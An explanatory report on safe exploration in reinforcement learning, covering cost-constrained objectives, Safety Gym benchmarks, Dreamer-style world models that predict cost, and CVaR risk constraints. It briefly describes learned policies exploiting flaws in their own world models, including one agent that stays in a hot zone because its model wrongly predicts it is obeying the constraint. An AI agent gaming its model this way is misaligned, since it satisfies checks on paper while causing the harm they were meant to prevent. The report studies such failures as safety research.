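# Safe exploration with learned world models, imagined trajectories and risk-level cost constraints

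## Learning by trial when some errors are costly

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some errors do real harm. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) receives a numerical reward for what it does and gradually learns to get more of it. The agent has to try actions to find out which ones are rewarded. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments for this problem, gives the example of a factory robot arm that starts its training by flailing at random while people work nearby. A barrier around the arm would protect them, but a car in traffic can't be fenced off, and practice in a hand-built simulator helps only as far as the simulator resembles the road.

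In one line of research, an agent learns a compact model of its surroundings from experience, practises inside that model, and keeps the harm the model predicts under a fixed limit.

### The robot, its reward and its cost

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) studies a simulated robot that sees only 64-by-64-pixel images from a forward-facing camera and must reach goals without hitting the objects around it. At each time step, the state of the world includes the robot's position and speed and the positions of the obstacles. The robot takes an action, such as turning or driving forward, and the state changes. The robot receives a reward for progress towards the goal. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that chooses the robot's next action based on what it knows. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is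 one run from start to finish. Because a good action may lead to reward only much later, most agents also train a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come.

The camera complicates this because no single image contains the whole state. For example, a pillar behind the robot is out of view but still there. The agent must carry information forward from earlier images in a compact vector called the latent state.

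Collisions could simply lower the reward. The standard formulation puts them on a separate signal, the cost, which is typically 1 for each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that the field takes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and C(π) for its expected total cost per episode. The task is then to

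maximise R(π) over policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the budget, and a person chooses it. Each kind of harm can have its own cost and budget. Papers differ slightly in how they total the costs. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) discounts later costs, so a collision far in the future counts for less, while *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) adds up undiscounted costs over an episode of fixed length.

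The constraint limits only the expected cost, so a single episode can far exceed the budget. With a budget of 25 unsafe steps, a robot complies exactly if it touches nothing in nine episodes out of ten and spends 250 steps pressed against a pillar in the tenth. As and colleagues point out that the constraint can be read as a bound on the probability of reaching a harmful state. This is right for small budgets, because the chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them. A budget of d = 0.01 therefore caps that chance at 1 per cent, but a budget of 25 puts no useful cap on it. Limiting the worst episodes requires a different constraint, such as one on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes.

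### Why a budget and not a penalty

The obvious alternative is to keep a single signal and subtract a fine from the reward for each unsafe step. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the fares are high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a budget, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training raises or lowers the fine (technically a Lagrange multiplier) until the car meets that rate. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess how large the fine should be.

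A good penalty weight is hard to guess. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1 it ran up massive costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe a similar search in *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning generally. They wanted to remove at least half of a neural network's connections, and bisection on the penalty weight took seven complete training runs to get within one percentage point of that level. They explain that a weight has no meaning on its own, because it sets an exchange rate between two quantities with different units and determines the level of compliance only indirectly. A budget has the same units as the thing it limits, so anyone can check whether the agent met it and see when it has been relaxed.

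There are also tasks where no weight makes the best plan meet the requirements, or where the only weight that does makes plans that violate them equally good. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves between a home state and two regions that it must monitor. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at home. Suppose a step at home earns 1. If a step in either region earns more than 1, the best plan is to enter one region and stay there. If it earns less, the best plan returns home every other step, which leaves half the time for two regions that together need two thirds. If one region earns more than the other, the agent has no reason to visit the lesser one. If both earn exactly 1, every plan earns the same, so the reward doesn't favor plans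 that meet the requirements. Choosing at random between the two moves available in each state solves the constrained version of the problem.

A cost budget is still not enough to ensure safety. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a constraint which holds on training data may fail on new data. Ray and colleagues address a deeper objection from critics of constrained reinforcement learning, which is that someone still has to write the cost function, and if it leaves out a kind of harm, the agent can cause that harm while staying within budget. They answer that people can help teach a cost function just as they can a reward function, and that a rule such as not striking a human should carry over between tasks, whereas a reward for assembling one product does not. The second claim is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture.

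### A safe result and safe learning

"Safe reinforcement learning" covers two aims that are easy to run together. One is a final policy that meets the budget, whatever happened on the way. The other is learning that stays within the budget throughout, so that C(πₙ) ≤ d for the policy πₙ that the agent uses in every episode n. Many well-known algorithms offer only the former: Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that they ensure safety at convergence and may break the constraint before it. For a robot that trains in simulation and then goes to work, that may be quite enough. For a robot that trains among people it is not. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, put the asymmetry well: an agent may earn poor rewards while it learns, but it may not exceed the budget while it learns. (Even this stricter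 aim concerns expected cost. An unlucky episode can still go over.)

Safe learning is impossible without prior knowledge. If a robot reaches a fork where one path leads over a cliff, and it knows nothing that distinguishes the paths, neither choice is guaranteed to be safe, whatever learning algorithm it uses. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) makes this point formally and therefore assumes a safe baseline policy, which designers might get by imitating an expert or by first training only to reduce cost. The update rule of Achiam and colleagues also depends on a safe starting policy, because in its exact form it is guaranteed to have a solution that meets the constraints only if the starting policy meets them.

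More recent work states what the agent must know. Vignola and colleagues assume a rough prior model of the environment with a known bound on its error. They also assume that at least one policy keeps its expected cost below d by some margin in every environment the bound allows. The prior model can come from a simulator or old recordings. The guarantee depends on the error bound being correct, and the bound has to be justified separately from the algorithm. Wendl and colleagues instead give the agent a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly, and the agent falls back on it when a new behaviour looks too risky.

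Some researchers drop this assumption and set a weaker goal. *SAMBA* (Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues, 2020) starts with no safe policy and no knowledge of the dynamics. It aims for a safe final policy and fewer visits to unsafe regions during training, but does not guarantee that any particular episode will be safe.

### Making the errors in a model

Model-free agents, which adjust the policy directly from real experience, are poorly suited to learning about collisions from only a few real ones. Ray and colleagues note that standard versions that do not store and reuse old experience must keep going through unsafe events to learn about them.

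With a world model, an agent can learn from errors without making them all in the real environment. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and in response to the agent's actions. For a safety-constrained agent, the model takes the current latent state and an action, and predicts the next latent state, the reward and the cost. The agent can apply the model repeatedly to produce whole trajectories without moving. This is called latent imagination. LAMBDA, the agent of As and colleagues, meets most of its unsafe events in these imagined trajectories. An imagined collision does no damage and uses only computing time. The agent also uses each real step to generate many imagined ones, so it needs fewer real steps.

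The model learns about danger from data, but the most informative data are dangerous to collect. An agent that avoids hazards records few of them, so its model is least reliable where mistakes matter most. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments. They add that the common strategy of exploring wherever the model is most uncertain makes the problem worse, because it sends the agent toward hazards if those are what the model is most uncertain about.

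Training can also magnify the model's mistakes. A policy trained in a flawed model tends to exploit the flaws. For example, if the model contains a gap between two pillars that doesn't exist in reality, the policy may learn to use it as a shortcut. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related hypothetical case in *Towards Safe World Models*. A robot approaches an obstacle hidden behind another object. Its internal state loses the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. A small delay then leaves the robot too little room to stop.

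What an agent ought to do about a doubtful prediction depends on where the doubt comes from. Vignola and colleagues write the environment as

next state = f(state, action) + w,

where f is a fixed function that the agent does not know and w is random noise. The noise is aleatoric uncertainty, chance in the environment itself, and no amount of data removes it. LAMBDA's test environments contain some by design: the simulator runs for a random number of steps before the robot sees its next image. Ignorance of f is epistemic uncertainty, which data can reduce. Wendl and colleagues represent it as a set of plausible models, namely all those that lie within a certain distance of the best current estimate, with a wide margin where data are thin and a narrow one where they are plentiful.

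Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance that a moving object will hit the robot. The object may swerve at random, or the agent may have seen too few such objects to predict their motion. If the motion is random, the robot should keep its distance however long it has trained. If the agent lacks data, a few careful observations from a distance would settle the question. An agent that doesn't distinguish these cases may explore in vain or stay cautious for longer than it needs to.

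### Safety Gym and its three measures

Most agents in this field learn in Safety Gym, a family of simulated environments introduced by Ray and colleagues. It has three robots, Point, which slides and turns on a plane, Car, which has two driven wheels, and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can be given one of three tasks. In Goal it moves to a succession of marked spots, in Button it presses whichever button is lit, and in Push it shoves a box to a target. The robot should avoid hazards (circles on the floor), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving "gremlins", and in Button it should also avoid the wrong buttons. Each task has two levels, with a few of these obstacles in level 1 and a dense arrangement in level 2, which makes 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random with every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a route.

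*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after support ended for a software package the original used. It added two robots, more tasks (including running under a speed limit), settings with several agents, and more realistic scenes for agents that work from camera images alone.

Three measures are usual:

- Episode return is the average sum of rewards per episode, and tells how well the agent does its task.
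- Episode cost is the average number of unsafe steps per episode, to compare with the budget d.
- Cost rate is the total cost over the whole of training divided by the total number of steps. It is the only one of the three that keeps account of harm done while learning.

Ray and colleagues set a cost limit of d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a training run that meets the limit on average has a cost rate of 0.025. This standard is lenient, since their Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps, and a run of that length at the target rate includes 250,000 unsafe steps. The average also leaves out when the unsafe steps happen, so a run whose cost rate swings widely can score the same as a steady one.

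Their 2019 results show why return and cost should be reported separately. Across the 18 environments, PPO, a standard algorithm that looks only at reward, earned more reward per episode than any method except the closely related TRPO, but its episodes were full of collisions. A version of PPO with an adjustable penalty cut the excess over budget to 2.6 per cent of PPO's and the cost rate to about a quarter, but kept only 24 per cent of the return. When Ji and colleagues repeated such comparisons, the trade-off was better in the speed-limit tasks, where the same method removed 98 per cent of the cost and earned 45 per cent less reward. Navigation remained harder. With the Point robot in the level 1 Goal task, the method earned 47 per cent of PPO's reward and still exceeded the cost limit by 50 per cent. All of these agents are model-free, and the constrained ones limit average cost.

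### The agent's loop

As and colleagues describe model-based learning as a cycle of collecting data, fitting a model and planning with it. With images and a cost constraint, the cycle opens out into six steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment with its current policy and records images, actions, rewards and costs. Where learning itself must be safe, the first policy comes from prior knowledge.
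2. It fits the world model to everything recorded so far, so that the latent state carries what it needs to predict reward and cost.
3. Starting from latent states in the recorded data, it rolls the model forward under the current policy for a limited number of steps.
4. Its critics estimate the reward and the cost that lie beyond the end of each imagined trajectory. A cautious agent adds an allowance for epistemic uncertainty to the cost.
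5. It changes the policy to raise the predicted return while holding the predicted cost to the budget, and gives cost more weight if the prediction is over d.
6. It returns to the real environment with the new policy, in some designs with a planner or a safety filter checking each action, and the costs it meets there correct the model.

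## Learning a model of the world that also predicts cost

LAMBDA and several later agents take their world model from Dreamer, an agent designed for tasks with a reward but no cost (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019, *Dream to Control*). *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduces the third version, DreamerV3. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds cost prediction to DreamerV3. All of these agents use a recurrent state-space model.

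### The recurrent state-space model

The model's latent state at time t has two parts. The recurrent state hₜ is a vector that carries memory forward. The stochastic latent zₜ stands for what is new at time t, and the model draws it at random from a probability distribution. Write xₜ for the camera image and aₜ for the action. At each step the model computes

- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), the recurrent state, from the previous latent state and action;
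- pₜ = p(zₜ | hₜ), the prior, which is a distribution over zₜ before the image arrives;
- qₜ = q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), the posterior, which is the encoder's distribution over zₜ once it has the image.

The random part lets the model represent several possible futures. If a moving obstacle may turn left or right, a model that makes a single fixed prediction tends to place it between the two paths, where it will never be. A prior can assign a probability to each turn, and each sample from the prior follows one of the two turns.

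The first Dreamer used continuous Gaussian variables for zₜ, and later versions use categorical ones. In SafeDreamer, zₜ has 48 variables with 48 possible values each, while a 64-by-64 colour image contains more than 12,000 numbers.

Several small networks, called heads, take both hₜ and zₜ as input. One reconstructs the image, one predicts the reward, and DreamerV3 has another that predicts whether the episode continues. A safety-constrained agent also has a cost head. Since cost in Safety Gym is usually 0 or 1, LAMBDA's cost head outputs the probability that a step is unsafe.

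### The training loss

While the model trains on recorded data it has the images, so it can draw zₜ from the posterior. In imagination there are no images, and it has only the prior. The training must therefore make the heads accurate and also bring the prior close to the posterior. SafeDreamer minimises the sum over a recorded sequence of

−ln P(imageₜ) − ln P(rewardₜ) − ln P(costₜ) + 0.5 · KL(sg(qₜ) ‖ pₜ) + 0.1 · KL(qₜ ‖ sg(pₜ)).

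The first three terms penalise each head for giving a low probability to what the agent recorded. If a collision occurred, the cost term is about 0.1 if the cost head had given it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the head had given it 0.01.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) marks a quantity that is treated as a constant during training. The fourth term therefore trains only the prior, to predict the encoder's output. The fifth trains only the encoder, to make its output easier to predict. Because the fifth term has a smaller weight, training adjusts the prior more than the encoder.

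The fifth term can favour latent states that contain no information, because those are the easiest to predict. To counter this, DreamerV3 switches off both divergence terms once they fall below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits. Hafner and colleagues explain that how strongly to simplify the latent state used to depend on the scene. Three-dimensional scenes are full of detail that control doesn't need, while in some games a few pixels decide the outcome. They found that a small weight combined with the 1-nat floor worked for both. A distant hazard can also be a few pixels wide, so this balance matters for predicting cost as well as reward.

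### One imagined rollout

Once the model fits the recorded data, the agent uses it to generate experience:

1. It takes a recorded sequence and uses the encoder to compute a latent state. The rollout thus starts from a situation that the robot has really been in.
2. The policy reads the latent state and samples an action.
3. The model computes the next recurrent state from the current latent state and that action.
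4. It draws the next stochastic latent from the prior.
5. The reward and cost heads give their predictions for the new latent state.
6. The agent repeats steps 2 to 5, for about 15 steps in SafeDreamer.
7. At the last state, one critic estimates the reward still to come and another estimates the cost.

Dreamer can run thousands of imagined trajectories in parallel because the model doesn't need to produce an image at any step. With its published settings, LAMBDA generates 12 million imagined steps for each real episode of 1,000 steps. Dreamer also holds the world model fixed while it trains the policy. Otherwise, training could reduce the predicted cost by changing the model's predictions instead of the policy's behaviour.

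Rollouts are short because prediction errors accumulate. SafeDreamer repeats every action four times, so 15 imagined steps cover about 60 of the 1,000 steps in an episode. Without a critic, the agent would ignore a collision just past that point. Hafner and colleagues tested this for reward and found that an agent with a learned estimate of later reward was much less sensitive to rollout length.

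### The λ-return for cost

The agent now has two sources of information about future cost, the predictions along the rollout and the critic's estimates at each state. The λ-return combines them. (This λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier, which often has the same symbol.) Write c(s) for the predicted cost in latent state s, V(s) for the cost critic's estimate, and H for the last state of the rollout. Huang and colleagues define

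C(sₜ) = c(sₜ) + γ · [(1 − λ) · V(sₜ₊₁) + λ · C(sₜ₊₁)] for t < H, and C(s_H) = V(s_H).

The discount factor γ makes later costs count slightly less. SafeDreamer sets γ = 0.997 and λ = 0.95.

Suppose that the robot drives towards a pillar for three steps. The cost head predicts 0, 0 and 1 for states s₁, s₂ and s₃. The critic has not yet learned much about this approach and gives V(s₂) = 0.2, V(s₃) = 0.6 and V(s₄) = 2, where s₄ is the end of the rollout. The calculation runs backwards:

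- C(s₄) = 2
- C(s₃) = 1 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 2) = 2.994
- C(s₂) = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 2.994) = 2.866
- C(s₁) = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 2.866) ≈ 2.72

The result for s₁ is the target for the critic's next update, and the policy also learns from it that this approach has a high cost. With λ = 0, the target would be 0.20 and depend only on the next state's estimate, so the predicted collision two steps later would have no effect yet. With λ = 1, it would be 2.98, but this setting ignores the intermediate estimates and relies on every step of the rollout being right. A high λ therefore lets a predicted collision affect the targets of earlier states sooner, but makes those targets more sensitive to errors in the model.

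This quantity is an estimate of average cost. SafeDreamer's critic outputs probabilities over a range of values, but the agent reduces them to a single number before comparing cost with the budget. Both SafeDreamer and LAMBDA therefore constrain the mean cost but not the tail of the cost distribution.

### Using the latent state without imagining

An agent can benefit from a latent state without training its policy on imagined trajectories. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) presents Safe SLAC, which trains a latent model to predict the next image, the reward and the probability of an unsafe step. Safe SLAC too limits average cost, but it uses the model only to turn a history of images and actions into a useful latent state.

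For each update, the agent draws a short sequence of real experience from its records and infers the latent states. It then trains a cost critic Q(z, a), which estimates the discounted cost that follows from taking action a in latent state z. The training target is the recorded cost plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next recorded state, using an action from the current policy. The policy is updated to favour actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost. Because the critic takes the action as an input, the agent can use it to compare actions without a rollout.

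This keeps errors in the cost head, and errors that build up over many predicted steps, out of the critic's targets. It also saves a great deal of computation. However, the critic then depends on collisions that have really happened, and its one-step targets carry information about them back to earlier states slowly. In the example above, a one-step target for s₁ would be the 0.20 that λ = 0 gives, and the critic would need repeated updates before the pillar affected it.

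Huang and colleagues describe Safe SLAC's performance on camera-only tasks as comparable to LAMBDA's. When they lowered the cost budget from 25 to 2, Safe SLAC's cost levelled off well above the near-zero level that SafeDreamer reached. They attribute this to inaccuracies in Safe SLAC's world model, but their comparison makes that hard to confirm because the two agents also differ in architecture, critic training and action selection.

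### When unsafe events are rare

The cost head usually has a sparser signal to learn from than the reward head. In Safety Gym, the reward changes at almost every step as the robot moves towards its goal, but most steps have a cost of 0. If an agent exactly meets the usual budget of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, a head that always predicts "safe" is right 97.5 per cent of the time. With a budget of 2 unsafe steps, it is right 99.8 per cent of the time.

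The logarithmic loss penalizes a confident prediction of zero when a collision occurs, but a head can still score fairly well by giving every step the same probability, 0.025. Its average prediction would be exactly right, but it would be useless for choosing actions because every action would appear equally dangerous. The cost term is also a single number, while the image term covers thousands of pixel values, so the cost term may have little influence on what the latent state retains.

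High accuracy can hide this failure. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested whether a simple classifier could tell from an encoded camera image that a pan of wax was too hot. The classifier was right 87 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe cases, was only 63 per cent, where random guessing would score 50.

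One remedy is to weight the classes. Kim and colleagues average the classifier's loss over safe and unsafe examples separately and add the two averages. In data with 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, each unsafe step would count 39 times as much as a safe one. They also let this loss update the whole world model used in the wax task, which pushes the encoder to keep information about safety. Weighting suits a yes-or-no alarm better than a budget, because a budget depends on the expected number of unsafe steps, and a probability head trained with such weights will overstate that number unless someone corrects its output.

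Another remedy is to collect failures on purpose. In *Risk-Triggered Search*, Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) start with an already trained world model and leave it unchanged. They generate the plans its policy would choose, along with perturbed versions, and use a simulator to label which ones break a safety rule. A small risk head learns from these labels. It trains on predicted latent states rather than encodings of real images, because in use it will have to judge predicted states, including their errors. On a simulated jointed arm, an agent that used this head to check and correct its plans broke a rule in 38 per cent of runs, down from 84.5 per cent. The head still misses many violations or detects them too late, and the method needs a setting where failures do no harm.

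Because costs are rare, most of the critic's targets are near zero and a few are large. SafeDreamer handles this with a method from DreamerV3. It compresses each target x to sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), and the critic predicts probabilities over a set of fixed values, or bins. The training target splits its weight between the two bins nearest to the compressed number. For example, a target of 2 becomes 1.10, so if the bins were at whole numbers, 90 per cent of the weight would go to bin 1 and 10 per cent to bin 2. This prevents a rare large cost from causing the enormous update that it could cause with a squared error.

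Designers can also set the cost budget to allow for an inaccurate cost estimate. Huang and colleagues wanted nearly zero cost and trained with a budget of 2 instead of the standard 25. They didn't choose 0 for their camera tasks because the cost head and critic output small positive values even in completely safe states, so the planner might reject every plan. The accuracy of the cost estimate therefore limits how strict a budget the agent can use.

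### With and without image reconstruction

The reconstruction term makes the model learn a lot that the policy never uses. *MuDreamer* (2024), which proposes a Dreamer without this term, explains that its purpose is to force all the information in the observation through the latent state. In 2019, Hafner and colleagues reasoned that training on reward alone should be enough with a large and varied dataset, but that learning about the images would probably help when data is limited and rewards are infrequent. That argument is stronger for cost, which is often rarer than reward.

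TD-MPC2 is the best-known alternative for continuous control. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) lists its five parts: an encoder, a latent dynamics function, a reward predictor, a critic and a policy that suggests actions. It has no decoder and, unlike Dreamer, no random latent. The model is trained to predict its own encoding of the next observation, the reward and the long-term return, so its latent state represents what is useful for control and leaves out details such as the texture of the floor.

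That is efficient when only reward matters. But such a model has little more reason to represent a vase that incurs a cost when broken, but doesn't affect reward, than to represent the floor's texture. Training the model to predict the next encoding doesn't necessarily preserve the vase, because leaving it out makes the encoding easier to predict. A designer who wants to constrain cost must therefore add cost to the training targets. The rarity of unsafe steps then matters more, because there is no image term in the loss to help the encoder retain what it needs to predict cost.

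The evidence on whether to use a world model with a decoder is indirect. Huang and colleagues removed or varied parts of SafeDreamer and found that the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state greatly affected its ability to reduce cost. Deng and colleagues found that the latent states of a decoder-free model were not enough in unfamiliar mazes. They had to add a separate map of risky areas, computed from the camera image, and look up the robot's predicted position on it. Neither experiment compares models with and without a decoder using the same cost head and the same data. Reconstruction seems the safer default, but it may still miss small hazards because they contribute little to the image loss.

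*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* points out that the usual tests of a world model don't directly measure how useful it is as a safety critic for actions the vehicle did not take. Its benchmark starts from a recorded driving situation, tries various waypoints and speeds that a planner could have chosen, and records what happens shortly afterwards. This is the right kind of test for a constrained agent, which must recognize dangerous actions before trying them.

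### Hazards that the latent state leaves out

A recurrent state can make up for a limited view if past observations contain the missing information. LAMBDA learned to walk with the four-legged Doggo robot from camera images alone, without measurements of its joint angles. But it failed to learn to push a box to its target in the level 1 Push task, which As and colleagues attribute to how much of the scene the robot can't see. Neither memory nor a better loss function can recover a hazard that the observations don't reveal in time.

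Kim and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. Their controllers override an action when the model predicts a failure, rather than keeping the mean or tail cost within a budget. In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. They used 180 recorded lifts to train two Dreamer-style models, one on colour images and the other on both colour and thermal images. In 20 trials each, the controller with thermal images always lifted the pan, while the colour-only controller failed to lift it in 17.

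They also estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety each kind of image removes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Colour images scored 0.22 and thermal images 0.80. Without temperature information, the model also predicted the effects of actions less accurately. In one recorded sequence where the arm lifted the pan, the colour-only model predicted that the lift would lead to overheating, so an agent using that model has no reason to prefer lifting.

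In a simulated version of this problem, a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone but appears burnt in colour images only after it leaves. The agent with thermal images accelerated out of the zone in time. The colour-only agent learned to stay inside, where it overheated but never saw itself burnt, so its model predicted that it was obeying the constraint.

Kim and colleagues partly solved the wax problem with a third model that needed thermal images only during training. It received only colour images as input but was trained to reconstruct the thermal images as well. Its controller lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. It had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it still could not tell from the colour images when the wax was about to overheat. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025) applies the same principle to safety-constrained Dreamer-type agents,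 giving them extra information only during training, and reports better safety and reward than existing methods.

In the second task, the arm had to tilt an opaque bottle, which might be empty or full of rice, without spilling any. The camera could not show what was in the bottle before a spill. The training data contained 650 movements, half of them with an empty bottle. A classifier that used colour images recognised spills almost perfectly once they had happened. But in 50 trials with a full bottle, the model that used only colour images predicted a spill risk below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the arm's finger made this mistake once.

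Here Kim and colleagues kept the models unchanged and adjusted the threshold for intervening. They took the 50 recorded spills and used the probability each model had predicted before each one to set the threshold so that the controller would miss about 12 per cent of such spills. This method, conformal prediction, achieves that rate only if future trials resemble the recorded ones. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model, so the colour-only controller had to stop at almost any sign of risk. Both controllers then spilled rice in 14 per cent of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the controller with touch allowed pouring in 60 per cent of trials and the colour-only controller in 18 per cent.

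## Setting the constraint with a risk level

LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and Safe SLAC set a budget on mean cost, which cannot distinguish steady minor harm from rare disasters. Suppose two robots run for episodes of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25. Robot A brushes against a vase for 20 steps in every episode. Robot B touches nothing in 19 episodes out of 20, but spends 400 steps pressed against a pillar in the other. Both have a mean cost of 20, so any budget on the mean that admits A also admits B.

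Training can produce policies like B's. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal near a hazard, with a budget of 15 for the mean cost. Over 300 test episodes the mean cost was 14.3, but the worst tenth of the episodes averaged 141.8. Almost all of the unsafe steps occurred in those 30 episodes. An agent with no constraint had a higher mean, 21.7, but its worst tenth averaged only 56.5. Zhang and Sjölund (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization*, explain how this can happen. A learner that compares only means selects a policy with a slightly lower mean cost even if its costs vary far more.

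### Value at risk, chance constraints and CVaR

Write C for the total cost of an episode and F(x) for the probability that C is at most x. The value at risk is the cost at the edge of the worst fraction α of episodes:

VaR_α(C) = F⁻¹(1 − α).

With α = 0.1, nine episodes in ten cost no more than this.

A chance constraint limits the probability of going over budget, P(C > d) ≤ α, which is the same as requiring VaR_α(C) ≤ d. The size of the overrun has no effect on whether the constraint is met. Robot B exceeds its budget in 5 per cent of episodes, so it passes at α = 0.1, and it would still pass if the cost of those episodes were 1,000 instead of 400.

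Conditional value at risk averages the cost over the whole of the worst fraction:

CVaR_α(C) = E[C | C ≥ VaR_α(C)].

This form is exact for continuous distributions. If many episodes share the cost at the edge of the worst fraction α, only enough of them count to make up that fraction. Robot B's worst tenth consists of the 5 per cent of episodes with a cost of 400 and another 5 per cent with a cost of zero, so its CVaR is 200. Robot A's is 20, so A meets a CVaR budget of 25 and B does not. Meeting the budget also satisfies the chance constraint, because the average cost of the worst episodes cannot be lower than the cost at their edge.

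Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, developed a method for investment portfolios that finds both quantities at once. For costs, the formula is

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(C − η, 0)] }.

η is a trial threshold. Raising it by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(C > η)/α from the second. The two changes cancel when P(C > η) = α, where η equals the value at risk. For robot B with α = 0.1, η = 0 gives 10 × 0.05 × 400 = 200, and η = 100 gives 100 + 10 × 0.05 × 300 = 250. The formula is useful in training because an agent can adjust η along with its policy and doesn't have to find the value at risk beforehand.

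CVaR has a disadvantage compared with a chance constraint. Wang and colleagues note that both need credible probabilities, but CVaR also needs an estimate of how the tail behaves, and few episodes provide data about the tail.

### Papers define α in opposite ways

In this report, α is the fraction of worst outcomes being averaged, so α = 0.1 averages the worst tenth and α = 1 gives the mean. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses α for the probability of satisfying the constraint, so the worst tenth is α = 0.9. A software tutorial, *stochastic risk measures*, does the same. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both conventions. One of its equations averages the worst fraction α of costs, and another discards the lowest fraction α and averages the rest. With α = 0.1, the first equation averages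 the worst tenth of outcomes and the second averages the worst nine tenths.

Some papers apply CVaR to reward, where the bad outcomes are the low ones. Others use β or ε for the risk level and keep α for something else. The quickest way to tell which convention a paper uses is to find the risk level at which CVaR equals the plain mean. If that level is 1, the paper uses the same convention as this report, and if it is 0, the paper uses the opposite one.

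### A worked example

If episode cost has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, CVaR has a simple formula. Write C = μ + σX, where X is a standard normal variable with density φ and distribution function Φ. The worst fraction α of outcomes are those with X ≥ k, where k = Φ⁻¹(1 − α). The average of X over these outcomes is

(1/α) · ∫ x φ(x) dx from k to infinity = φ(k)/α,

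because the derivative of φ(x) is −x φ(x). The normal curve is symmetric, so φ(k) = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)), and therefore

CVaR_α(C) = μ + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α.

Take a policy with a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and a budget of 25:

| Risk level α | φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α | VaR | CVaR | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.195 | 7.2 | 21.95 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.497 | 14.8 | 24.97 | just |
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 20.0 | 27.98 | no |
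| 0.1 | 1.755 | 32.8 | 37.55 | no |

To meet the constraint at α = 0.1, the agent could either lower its mean cost to 7.45 with the same standard deviation, or keep the mean at 20 and cut the standard deviation to 2.85. A constraint on the mean gives the agent no reason to reduce the standard deviation.

Yang gives the correct formula, but *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) incorrectly prints the factor as φ(α)/Φ(α), and Zhang and Sjölund repeat the error. In the example, the incorrect version gives 27.35 at α = 0.1 instead of 37.55. It never adds more than 0.8 standard deviations, however small α is, so an agent using it would never be more cautious than the correct formula would make it at α = 0.5.

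The budget sets how much harm is allowed, in unsafe steps per episode, and the risk level separately sets which episodes that limit applies to. In the example, a mean budget of 7.45 is as strict as a budget of 25 at α = 0.1, but only while the standard deviation stays at 10. If the policy becomes more erratic, its worst episodes can get worse while it still meets the mean budget.

If costs are never negative, a constraint on the mean guarantees only that CVaR_α ≤ mean/α. A policy with a mean cost of 14.3 could therefore average 143 over the worst tenth of outcomes. The 141.8 in Yang's experiment was close to this limit.

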